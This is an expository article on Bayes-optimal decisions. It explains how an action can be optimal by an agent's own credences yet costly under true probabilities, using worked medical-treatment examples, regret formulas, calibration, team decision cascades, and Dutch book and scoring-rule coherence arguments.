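# Bayes-optimal action: optimal by the agent's own beliefs, not by the facts

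## What it means for an action to be Bayes-optimal

In decision theory, an action is Bayes-optimal when no other available action has a higher expected utility under the agent's own probabilities and preferences. The definition does not require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. A hiker who is nearly certain of a dry day and hates carrying weight acts Bayes-optimally by leaving the raincoat at home, even if rain is in fact almost certain. Any mistake is in the hiker's belief about the weather rather than in the decision based on it.

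An agent can therefore always act Bayes-optimally and still have badly calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated when, for example, the events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is easy to forget that Bayes-optimal action doesn't require calibration, partly because statisticians and machine-learning researchers also use "Bayes-optimal" for a standard that does depend on the facts.

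### Beliefs, losses and the choice between actions

A decision problem has a set of possible states of the world, one of which is actual, and a set of actions. The agent does not know which state is actual. A loss function $L(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, with higher numbers for worse results. Economists usually prefer a utility function, where higher numbers are better. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the two rank actions the same way.

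The agent's beliefs come in as credences. A credence is an agent's own probability for a proposition, here the proposition that the world is in state $s$. The credences an agent starts from, before the evidence in question, form its prior. When the agent observes something, $o$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$c(s\mid o)=\frac{c(s)\,c(o\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}c(s')\,c(o\mid s')}$$

Here $c(s)$ is the agent's prior credence in state $s$, and $c(o\mid s)$ is its credence that it would see $o$ if $s$ were the state. The observation comes from the world, but the agent's own assumptions determine whether it raises or lowers the agent's credence in a state, and by how much.

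The expected loss of an action is its average loss over the states, with each state weighted by the agent's credence in it. The Bayes-optimal action makes that average as small as possible:

$$a^*(o)=\arg\min_a\sum_s c(s\mid o)\,L(s,a)$$

This formula has two inputs, a credence and a loss function. It does not include the true probability of each state, which is the probability given by the process that actually produces the outcomes.

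The Bayes-optimal action depends on the agent's loss function as well as its credences. Suppose a mechanic has to estimate how long a repair will take, and has a credence of 0.6 in one day, 0.2 in two days and 0.2 in ten. If the penalty is the square of the error, the Bayes-optimal estimate is the mean, three days. With the same credences but a penalty equal to the absolute error, the optimal estimate is the median, one day.

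Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, applies the same optimisation to an agent that chooses a policy in advance, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each observation. The expected utility of a policy splits into one part per observation, so the agent can maximise each part separately by choosing the action that is best under the probabilities updated on that observation. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture of two actions has an expected utility between theirs. Simeone also considers a risk-averse agent, which maximises the level of utility it can be, say, 95% sure of reaching, and so may choose a different action given the same probabilities. "Bayes-optimal" usually means best on average, so any dislike of risk has to be included in the utilities.

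### The treatment example

A physician must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease. The loss is 9 for leaving a sick patient untreated, 1 for treating a healthy one, and 0 for either correct choice.

| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Withhold treatment | 9 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the physician's credence that the patient has the disease. Treating then has an expected loss of $1-p$, and withholding has an expected loss of $9p$. Treatment is Bayes-optimal when

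$$1-p\le 9p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p\ge 0.1.$$

At a credence of exactly 0.1, the two actions are equally good, because the physician expects nine in ten such patients to be healthy, and nine needless treatments are as bad as one missed case. The convention here is to treat when the actions tie.

The example applies a standard tool in medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) compares the physician's own estimate of the probability of disease with thresholds for testing and treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula. If $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not, the threshold is $1/(1+B/H)$. With $B=9$ and $H=1$, the threshold is 0.1. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, $H$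 is 2 and the threshold rises to about 0.18.

The derivation assumes that the stakes stay the same whatever the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that medicine often breaks this assumption. Doctors define some conditions, such as a recurrent blood clot, by the event that treatment aims to prevent. The event then enters the calculation twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. The example here keeps the probability and the loss separate.

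Evidence changes the decision only if it moves the agent's credence across the threshold. A National Academies Press text on diagnostic testing describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. With a treatment threshold of 0.1, the physician would treat either way, so the test would be useless for this decision.

Now take a test that comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. A physician whose prior is 0.04 moves, after a positive result, to

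$$\frac{0.04\times0.9}{0.04\times0.9+0.96\times0.2}\approx0.16$$

and treats. A colleague whose prior is 0.01 moves to about 0.04 and withholds treatment. The two physicians agree about the test, the loss function and the result. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly and both act Bayes-optimally, yet they would do opposite things to the same patient. At most one of the two priors can equal the true probability of disease among such patients, and nothing in either physician's reasoning reveals which one, if any.

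The outcome doesn't determine whether an action was Bayes-optimal either. If the patient turns out to be healthy, withholding treatment was the hindsight-best action, meaning the one that does best given the actual outcome. It would still be hindsight-best if the true probability of disease had been 0.5 and treatment had had a much higher expected utility.

### Where credences and utilities come from

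So far we have assumed that the agent has a credence and a loss function. In works published between 1931 and 1954, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage tried to show that any agent with consistent preferences has both, and that an observer could in principle infer them from its choices.

Ramsey, a philosopher, began with conditional prospects, of the form "this if $p$ is true, that if it is not". The first step is to find a proposition $p$ whose truth makes no difference to the agent in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Suppose the agent prefers outcome $\omega_1$ to outcome $\omega_2$, yet does not care whether it gets $\omega_1$ if $p$ and $\omega_2$ otherwise, or the other way round. Writing $U$ for utility and $P$ for the credence in $p$, this indifference means that

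$$U(\omega_1)P+U(\omega_2)(1-P)=U(\omega_2)P+U(\omega_1)(1-P).$$

Since the two utilities differ, $P$ must be 0.5, as the algebra in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows. The proposition therefore works like a fair coin. If the agent values an outcome exactly as much as a coin flip between two others, its utility is halfway between theirs. An observer can build a whole utility scale by repeating this step.

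Ramsey's method derives the agent's credences last, as Bradley explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. If the agent is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 3 and a prospect worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, its credence in rain is 0.3. Elliott later gave a version of the theorem that doesn't use ethically neutral propositions, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*.

De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) treats probability as subjective. In his later *Theory of Probability*, a probability is the rate at which a person is willing to bet, and it does not exist outside the mind. Savage's axioms (1954) concern preferences among acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every state. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event occurs, those shared outcomes should not affect which act the agent prefers. Anyone who satisfies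 all the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, which their choices determine uniquely.

These derivations give credences a meaning in terms of behaviour, but they do not make credences accurate. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2007) describes a graduate student who assigns probability 1 to being among the best economists in the world. The student fails the preliminary exams, updates by Bayes' rule, and concludes that the professors are not smart enough to recognise the student's ideas. Because the student assigned probability 0 to being less than brilliant, updating on an exam result cannot raise that probability. The student's choices may all satisfy Savage's axioms, but Gilboa and colleagues still call the student delusional.

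### Two uses of "Bayes-optimal"

In decision theory, an action's expected score is calculated from the agent's own credences. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), a paper on how researchers should judge people's decisions, defines the normative action by starting with the probabilities the agent perceives before a signal arrives, updating them on the signal, and picking the action with the highest expected score.

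In statistical learning the expectation runs over the distribution that generates the data. Call it $D$. The Bayes classifier assigns to each case, described by its features $x$, the label that is most probable under $D$, and no other classifier with access to the same features makes fewer errors on average. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach under $D$. For predictors that output a probability that some label $y$ equals 1, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) defines the Bayes-optimal predictor as

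$$p^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_D[y\mid x],$$

the true probability of the label given the features. Nobody needs to believe $p^*$ for it to be optimal in this sense, and usually nobody knows it. For a process as complicated as the onset of a medical condition, researchers are unlikely ever to find it, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) acknowledges.

The two definitions are easy to confuse because they share a formula and differ only in the distribution that goes into it. Related terms do little to clarify the difference. In Bayesian statistics, "Bayes risk" often means expected loss averaged over a prior, with no reference to $D$. The word "true" can also mislead. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) contrasts actions that are optimal under an approximate posterior with those that are optimal under the "true posterior",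 meaning the posterior that exact calculation would give from the model and the data. If the model's assumptions about the world are wrong, the exact posterior will be wrong too.

Suppose a patient's true probability of disease, given the symptoms, is 0.25, a physician's credence is 0.08, and treatment minimizes expected loss when the probability of disease is above 0.1. In the decision theorist's sense, the Bayes-optimal action is to withhold treatment, because the physician's credence is below the threshold. In the other sense, which uses the true probability, it is to treat. The two senses agree whenever the credence and the true probability fall on the same side of 0.1. Otherwise, acting on the credence can lead to a much higher expected loss than acting on the true probability.

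### Calibration and the true conditional probability

A set of forecasts is calibrated when events given probability $p$ happen in a proportion $p$ of cases. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Calibration is always relative to a distribution of cases. A predictor $q$ is perfectly calibrated under a distribution $D$ if $\mathbb{E}_D[y\mid q(x)=v]=v$ for every value $v$ it outputs.

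The Brier score measures more than calibration. For yes-or-no events, it is the mean of $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. This is the modern form, used in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scores are twice as large. In one example from that paper, with ten forecasts and three rainy days, the forecasts scored 0.095 in modern units. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten days, but it would have scored 0.21 and been much less useful for deciding each day whether to carry an umbrella.

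Issuing a forecast is also an action, and under squared-error loss, the Bayes-optimal forecast is the forecaster's own credence. Such a forecast can still be poorly calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that when the stated probability was 0.8 or more, it rained only half the time. If the forecasters reported their own credences, each forecast was Bayes-optimal even though they were badly overconfident about rain.

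A predictor that reports the true conditional probability cannot go wrong in this way. For any value $v$ that $p^*$ takes,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_D[y\mid p^*(x)=v]&=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathbb{E}_D[y\mid x]\,\big|\,p^*(x)=v\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}_D[p^*(x)\mid p^*(x)=v]=v.\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the law of iterated expectation. We can find how often the event happens in a group of cases by working out its probability for each kind of case and then averaging over the group. The second line replaces the inner expectation with $p^*(x)$, which is defined as that expectation.

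Now let the predictor be an agent's credence, $q(x)=\mathbb{E}_Q[y\mid x]$, where $Q$ is the distribution the agent believes in. The first step still holds, but the second gives only

$$\mathbb{E}_D[y\mid q(x)=v]=\mathbb{E}_D[p^*(x)\mid q(x)=v].$$

The right-hand side is the average true probability among the cases to which the agent gave credence $v$. It need not equal $v$ when $Q$ differs from $D$. The proof works if every expectation is taken under $Q$, but then it shows only that the agent is calibrated by its own beliefs.

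Suppose a clinic sees two equally large groups of patients, with true probabilities of disease of 0.05 and 0.25. A predictor that reports those numbers is calibrated, but a physician with credences of 0.02 and 0.08 is not, since a quarter of the second group has the disease. Withholding treatment from everyone is still Bayes-optimal by the physician's credences.

Calibration does not imply optimality in the statistical sense either. A predictor that gives every patient at this clinic the overall rate, 0.15, is also calibrated, as Simeone notes of base rates in general. A physician who relies on it treats everyone, at an average loss of 0.85 per patient. A physician who knew each group's true probability would treat only the second group, at an average loss of 0.60. Simeone proves that acting on a calibrated forecast gives the lowest average loss possible with the forecast alone, but this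 does not establish how much information the forecast omits. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) shows that a predictor matches the true conditional probability exactly when it is calibrated and also gives higher forecasts to cases with higher true probabilities. The flat 0.15 fails the second condition because it gives both groups the same forecast.

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about which action is optimal if they use different loss functions. The ordinary Bayes classifier counts all errors as equally bad, which puts its threshold at 0.5, so it labels a patient with a true probability of 0.25 as healthy. If leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 9 and treating a healthy one has a loss of 1, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the same true probability calls for treatment. With those losses and a credence of 0.08, withholding treatment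 is optimal. Each of these verdicts can properly be called "Bayes-optimal", so readers need to know which distribution and loss function the term refers to.

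## How a wrong belief makes a Bayes-optimal action costly

When a physician's credence and the true probability of disease fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold, the loss from acting on the credence depends on the stakes and the true probability. How far the credence is from the true probability makes no further difference, so a small error in belief can do more harm than a very large one.

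### Three standards for one action

We can judge an action by three standards. The hindsight-best action is best given what actually happens, the Bayes-optimal action is best by the agent's credences, and the action with the lowest true expected loss is best by the true probabilities.

Suppose a patient's true probability of disease is 0.3, the treatment threshold is 0.1, and the physician's credence is 0.05. Treating is best under the true probability, but withholding treatment is Bayes-optimal by the physician's credence. Withholding is also best in hindsight for the 70% of such patients who turn out to be healthy. Someone who judged by outcomes alone would approve of the physician's decision in those cases, even though treating all such patients would give better results on average.

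### What a true probability can be

The patient either already has the disease or doesn't, so it's unclear what a true probability of 0.3 could be. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) sorts theories of probability by whether they apply primarily to individual cases or to groups.

On one individual reading, a probability is a propensity or objective chance. A particular coin toss has a propensity to land heads, much as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill anyone who eats it. Under the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, if you learn that the chance of an event is 0.6, and nothing else, your credence should become 0.6. As Dawid points out, the principle doesn't help you work out what the chance is. This reading also fits diagnosis awkwardly, because if the disease is already there, its chance is arguably 1, and the best action under the true probability is then the one that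 is best in hindsight.

On a frequency reading, 0.3 is the proportion of similar patients who have the disease. But every patient belongs to many groups of similar patients. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ because they use different information. Dawid concludes that an individual risk can be essentially unique, but only relative to a specified body of information, and that typically nobody can compute it.

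In the treatment example, then, the true probability could mean the frequency of disease among patients who look the same to the physician. A further test would divide those patients into smaller groups with different frequencies. With complete information, every group's frequency would be 0 or 1.

Even someone who thinks that all probabilities are personal, as de Finetti did, can make sense of this. Suppose your credences about a sequence of patients don't depend on the order in which you see them, a property called exchangeability. De Finetti proved that you must then be certain that the frequency of disease will settle at some limit. If you learned the limit, you would adopt it as your credence for each patient, even if you don't think of it as a chance. If you then learned something that set one patient apart, you would stop deferring to the limit for that patient, just as a teacher who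 finds out that Karl is unusually bright would stop using the average failure rate for him.

We can compare policies using only outcomes and frequencies, without giving any single patient a probability. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the loss is 9 for each missed case and 1 for each needless treatment. The total loss is 2,700 if no one is treated and 700 if everyone is, an average difference of 2 per patient.

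It also doesn't matter here whether some patients are at higher risk than others. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and the average loss from treating everyone or no one depends only on that average. If risks do vary, though, we can't claim that the physician misjudged this particular patient on the basis of one outcome, since a patient with a 5% risk and a patient with a 30% risk may both turn out to be healthy. Even a group's risk is hard to estimate precisely from a sample. The *Commentary* discusses a sample of 116 offenders with an observed risk of 35%, and notes that another 116 would very likely give a different figure.

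### The regret formula

Let $b$ be the loss from a miss, such as leaving a sick patient untreated, and $c$ the loss from a false alarm, such as treating a healthy one. Correct decisions have no loss. Let $p$ be the true probability of disease and $q$ the physician's credence. The physician treats when $q$ is at least the treatment threshold $t=c/(b+c)$.

Under the true probability, withholding treatment has an expected loss of $pb$, and treating has an expected loss of $(1-p)c$. The difference is

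$$pb-(1-p)c=(b+c)p-c=(b+c)(p-t).$$

When $p$ is above $t$, this is positive and treating is better. A physician whose credence is also above $t$ treats and has no regret, meaning no extra expected loss compared with the best available action. A physician whose credence is below $t$ withholds treatment and has a regret of $(b+c)(p-t)$. When $p$ is below $t$, the same reasoning applies with the actions reversed. So

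$$\text{regret}=\begin{cases}(b+c)\,|p-t| & \text{if } p \text{ and } q \text{ are on opposite sides of } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The credence $q$ only determines which case applies. It does not appear in the amount.

*Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs* (Seo, Raman and Varshney, 2019) distinguishes an agent's perceived risk, its expected loss by its own belief, from the true risk that an outside oracle would calculate. The table gives both risks for physicians with different credences when $b=9$, $c=1$ and the true probability is 0.3.

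| Credence | Bayes-optimal action | Expected loss by own credence | True expected loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Withhold | 0.45 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.09 | Withhold | 0.81 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | Treat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Treat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The physician with a credence of 0.05 expects to lose 0.45 by withholding treatment and 0.95 by treating, so withholding looks better. In fact, withholding has an expected loss of 2.7, while treating has an expected loss of 0.7. The regret of 2.0 comes entirely from the belief, since the physician chooses correctly given that belief.

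A physician whose credence that the patient is sick is 0.9 is much further from the truth, with an error of 0.6 instead of 0.25, but the error does no harm because a perfectly informed colleague would do the same thing. Improving a belief doesn't always help, either. A physician who moves from 0.05 to 0.09 gets closer to the truth but still withholds treatment.

Regret is at most $(b+c)$ times the error in the credence, because the distance from $p$ to $t$ is at most the distance from $p$ to $q$ when $p$ and $q$ are on opposite sides of $t$. With these losses, an error of 0.02 can cause a regret of at most 0.2. The direction of the error also matters. A physician can lose up to 9 by wrongly withholding treatment, when the patient is certain to be sick, but at most 1 by wrongly treating.

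How much harm a wrong belief does depends on which decisions rely on it. Suppose a surgeon must decide whether to operate on the same patient, but a needless operation and a missed one now each have a loss of 9, so the threshold for operating is 0.5. A surgeon with a credence of 0.05 rightly doesn't operate. A surgeon with a credence of 0.9 does, and has a regret of $18\times0.2=3.6$. In the first decision, the credence of 0.05 led to regret and the credence of 0.9 didn't.

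### Jackson's three drugs

Even an agent with accurate credences can have good reason to choose an action that it knows isn't the best in hindsight. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave an example in 1991, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A physician, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

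Suppose a complete cure has a loss of 0, partial relief a loss of 1, and death a loss of 1,000, and drug A is certain to give partial relief. Jill's credence that B is the cure is 0.5, so B and C each have an expected loss of 500. Drug A has a loss of 1, so it is Bayes-optimal. Yet Jill knows that A is not the hindsight-best drug, because one of the other two would cure John.

Jill's beliefs needn't be wrong. Suppose blood type determines which drug is the cure, and patients like John are evenly split between the two types. Jill's credence of 0.5 then equals the true probability, so prescribing A has no regret, even though it is sure to do worse than the drug she would have chosen if she had known John's blood type.

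Jill's case also shows that the action most likely to be best may not be Bayes-optimal. If she were 99% sure that drug B was the cure, its expected loss would still be 10, against 1 for drug A. She would need to be at least 99.9% sure before B became Bayes-optimal. *Increasingly Subjective 'Oughts'* (2010) describes a similar choice with ten lives at stake. One of two options saves all ten people and the other saves none, but the agent can't tell which is which. A third option is certain to save nine. Guessing between the first two saves five people on average, so the agent should choose the third option.

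Philosophers disagree about what such cases show about moral rightness. Objectivists hold that the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences. The objectivist Fred Feldman discusses a case with the same structure as Jackson's and insists that the physician ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason thinks the example doesn't refute Feldman by itself, since it relies on an intuition that Feldman doesn't share. Mason nevertheless defends prospectivism, the view that the right action is the one it is rational to choose given the agent's unavoidable ignorance.

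Mason and Spelman also disagree about whose probabilities count. Mason uses the beliefs and probability estimates of a reasonable agent, because an agent's actual beliefs could be crazy. *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (Spelman, 2017) defends subjectivism, which uses the agent's actual beliefs. Spelman imagines a doctor who has good evidence that a drug is safe and likely to work, prescribes it, and kills the patient. Spelman argues that the doctor violated no moral obligation, but accepts that doing nothing would have been morally better.

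Like Spelman's account, Bayes-optimality uses the agent's actual credences. On Mason's account, a Bayes-optimal action can be morally wrong if the agent's credences are unreasonable. Jill's choice meets both standards, and is wrong only when judged by information she didn't have when she chose.

### Optimal on average, but in no possible environment

In Jackson's case, the safe drug is never the best one, whatever the facts are. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over many steps. The agent has only credences about which of several environments it is in.

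Their proof uses two environments, each with a credence of 0.5, and three actions.

| Action | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent that knew it was in environment A would always choose switch 1, and one that knew it was in environment B would always choose switch 2. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should always stay. Combining the advice of an expert on each environment couldn't produce this policy, because neither expert would ever recommend staying.

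This proposition covers only policies without memory, which can't use what happened earlier. An agent that sees and remembers its rewards could try switch 1 once, find out which environment it is in, and then collect a reward of 1 at every later step. Trying switch 1 is worth the risk if enough steps remain.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that a policy can be almost certain to be optimal and still be a bad choice. Suppose switching earns 1 per step with probability 0.99 and loses 200 per step with probability 0.01, while staying earns nothing. "Always switch" is the optimal policy with probability 0.99, but it loses about 1 per step on average. Choosing at random between switching and staying loses half as much.

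The same problem arose with agents trained to identify clothing in images. Each agent had to keep guessing until it was right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm, trained on 10,000 images, learned to give one label for each image. On new images, it sometimes chose the wrong label and then repeated it at every step. Agents that tried a different label after a mistake did better. Repeating a guess is harmless for an agent that already knows every label, so training on familiar images didn't discourage it.

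This assumes that the agent's credences are accurate. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward in new conditions if the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. In the example with three actions, let $r$ be the true probability of environment A. Switch 1 has an expected reward of $r-2(1-r)=3r-2$, which is positive only when $r$ is above 2/3. By symmetry, switch 2 is worth choosing only when $r$ is below 1/3. An agent with a credence of 0.5 stays, so it has no regret if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If $r$ is 0.9, staying has a regret of 0.7 per step.

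### When false beliefs help a team

If an agent acts alone and interprets its evidence correctly, no prior gives it a lower true expected loss than the true prior. In a team, however, slightly wrong priors can do better.

*Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) studies agents who answer the same yes-or-no question in turn. In its main example, the true probability that the answer is "no" is 0.3, and both kinds of error have a loss of 1. Alexis goes first, using a noisy private signal. Blake sees her decision but not her signal, and combines that decision with a private signal of his own. Only Blake's decision counts for the team. Each agent tries to minimise their own expected loss and assumes that the other has the same prior.

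If both agents start with the true value of 0.3, Blake's true expected loss is 0.2214. The lowest loss, 0.2186, comes when Alexis starts with a credence of 0.38 in "no" and Blake with 0.23.

Alexis's error helps because her decision is also evidence for Blake. The private signal is centred on 0 if the answer is "no" and on 1 if it is "yes", with noise of variance 1. Alexis decides "yes" when her signal is above

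$$\tfrac12+\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is her credence in "no". At the true value of 0.3, this cut-off is about −0.35, and she decides "yes" in 83% of cases. Her decision usually tells Blake little that he didn't already expect. At 0.38 the cut-off rises to about 0.01, and she decides "yes" in 74% of cases. Her own expected loss goes up slightly, from 0.253 to 0.262, but her decisions become more useful to Blake.

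Blake's error helps for a different reason. He doesn't know Alexis's credence, so he misjudges how strong her evidence must have been, and his false prior partly offsets that mistake. When she decides "no", Blake's correct credence in "no", before he uses his own signal, is 0.57. If he starts from the true prior and assumes that she did too, he arrives at 0.64. Starting from his false prior of 0.23 gives him 0.62, which is closer. When she decides "yes", the correct credence in "no" is 0.20. The true prior would give him 0.23, while his false prior gives him 0.19, which is again closer.

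If Blake knew both the true prior and Alexis's actual cut-off, his expected loss would fall further, to about 0.2177. His false prior is useful only because he is wrong about her cut-off. Alexis's false prior would still be useful if he knew both, because with the true prior she would choose the cut-off that is best for her own accuracy, not the one most informative for Blake.

The gains are small. In two other cases with unequal noise, Seo and colleagues found that using the true prior increased the loss by at most about 0.004 in one and 0.006 in the other. But the effect also occurs at priors other than 0.3. They prove that, for two agents with this kind of noise, the true prior is best for both only if it is 0, 1 or the value at which "yes" and "no" have the same expected loss before any evidence. When both errors are equally bad, that value is 0.5.

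Helpful errors in belief are also hard to exploit because choosing them requires knowing the true prior. When Blake has to choose a partner using only his own belief, he often chooses the wrong one. The requirement is weaker in large teams whose members all report separately to one final decision-maker. For these star networks, Seo and colleagues show that as the number of members grows, giving them all the same fixed belief becomes as good as any other arrangement, measured by how fast the final decision-maker's expected loss shrinks. The best fixed belief doesn't depend on the true prior, so a designer could choose it without knowing that prior.

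## What consistent beliefs guarantee and what they leave open

An agent rarely knows the true probabilities, but it can still check whether its credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. No credence may be negative, and anything certain by logic must have a credence of 1. If two events can't both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen must equal the sum of the credences in each. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain breaks these laws, because the two should add up to 1.

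Incoherent credences have two defects that an agent could find without checking the weather. The agent would accept as fair a set of bets that together are sure to lose money, and some other set of credences would be more accurate whatever happens. Coherent credences have neither defect, but they can still be badly wrong about the weather.

### Bets that are sure to lose

Suppose an agent thinks a bet is fair when its price equals the agent's credence in winning. With credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the agent will pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 1.2 in total and exactly one pays out, so the agent is certain to lose 0.2. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the agent would sell both tickets for 0.8 in total and pay out 1, again losing 0.2.

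Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), gives the general form. Let $A$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi$ be the agent's credence in the event. A fair bet returns $c(A-\pi)$, where the stake $c$ is positive if the agent buys the ticket and negative if the agent sells it. Coherence requires that no choice of stakes makes the combined return

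$$\sum_i c_i(A_i-\pi_i)$$

negative in every state.

The addition law follows from this requirement. Take two events that can't both happen, with credences $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $\pi_3$ be the credence that one or the other happens. The agent buys a ticket on each event and sells a ticket on "one or the other". The payouts always cancel, which leaves the agent with $\pi_3-\pi_1-\pi_2$. If that number is negative, the agent has a sure loss, and if it is positive, reversing the stakes produces one. The agent avoids a sure loss only if $\pi_3=\pi_1+\pi_2$.

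Coherence is also enough to prevent a sure loss. Every fair bet has an expected return of zero by a coherent agent's own credences, and so does any finite combination of fair bets. A combination that lost in every state would have a negative expected return, so no finite combination of fair bets can guarantee a loss.

The argument relies on a close link between credences and betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the counterexample of a person who hates the anxiety of gambling and so reasonably refuses a cheap bet on something she is confident about. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that incoherent people would really go bankrupt, since such people would notice their losses and change their behaviour. They also consider an evolutionary version, in which incoherent agents gradually die out. That process needs many similar choices, and people who face them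 usually have enough data to form sensible probabilities anyway.

These objections count against the prediction that incoherent agents will lose money. They count less against the interpretation that the philosopher David Christensen and others prefer, in which the sure loss is a symptom of inconsistent valuations. The agent in the rain example would pay 1.2 for two tickets that are together worth exactly 1.

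### Forecasts that another forecast always beats

The second guarantee is about accuracy instead of money. The table gives the Brier penalty for four pairs of credences. The penalty is the squared error for "rain" plus the squared error for "no rain".

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
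| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.9602 | 0.0002 |

The incoherent pair in the first row has a higher penalty than 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the weather, so 0.5 and 0.5 strongly dominates it. One forecast strongly dominates another when its penalty is lower in every state, and weakly dominates it when its penalty is at least as low in every state.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this pattern is general. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters always expect the lowest penalty from reporting their actual credence. Under the Brier rule, for instance, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. For any continuous proper scoring rule, the theorem has two parts:

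- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast even weakly dominates it.
- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast strongly dominates it.

The theorem covers any finite list of events, including overlapping events. Suppose a forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 but rain of any kind only 0.55. This is incoherent, because heavy rain is a kind of rain. The penalty is 0.205 if it rains heavily, 1.105 if it rains lightly and 1.205 if it stays dry. A coherent forecast of 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for any rain has penalties of 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17, which are lower in all three cases.

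A picture helps explain why the theorem is true. Each forecast is a point whose coordinates are the credence in rain and the credence in no rain. Rain is the point (1, 0), no rain is (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance between these two points is 0.02, and the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to either outcome is 0.50. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either outcome is the sum of the two, 0.52. Moving to the line therefore reduces the penalty by 0.02 whether or not it rains. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure of divergence that works in a similar way.

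The first part of the theorem follows from the definition of a proper rule. A coherent forecaster's credences give their own forecast a strictly lower expected penalty than any other. A rival forecast with a penalty at least as low in every state would have an expected penalty at least as low, so no such rival can exist.

The choice of scoring rule matters. If the penalty were the absolute error, the pairs 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 0.5, would both score 1 in both states. No pair would strongly dominate any other, because every pair's penalties in the two states add up to 2. Absolute error isn't proper, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 can expect a lower penalty by reporting 0.65.

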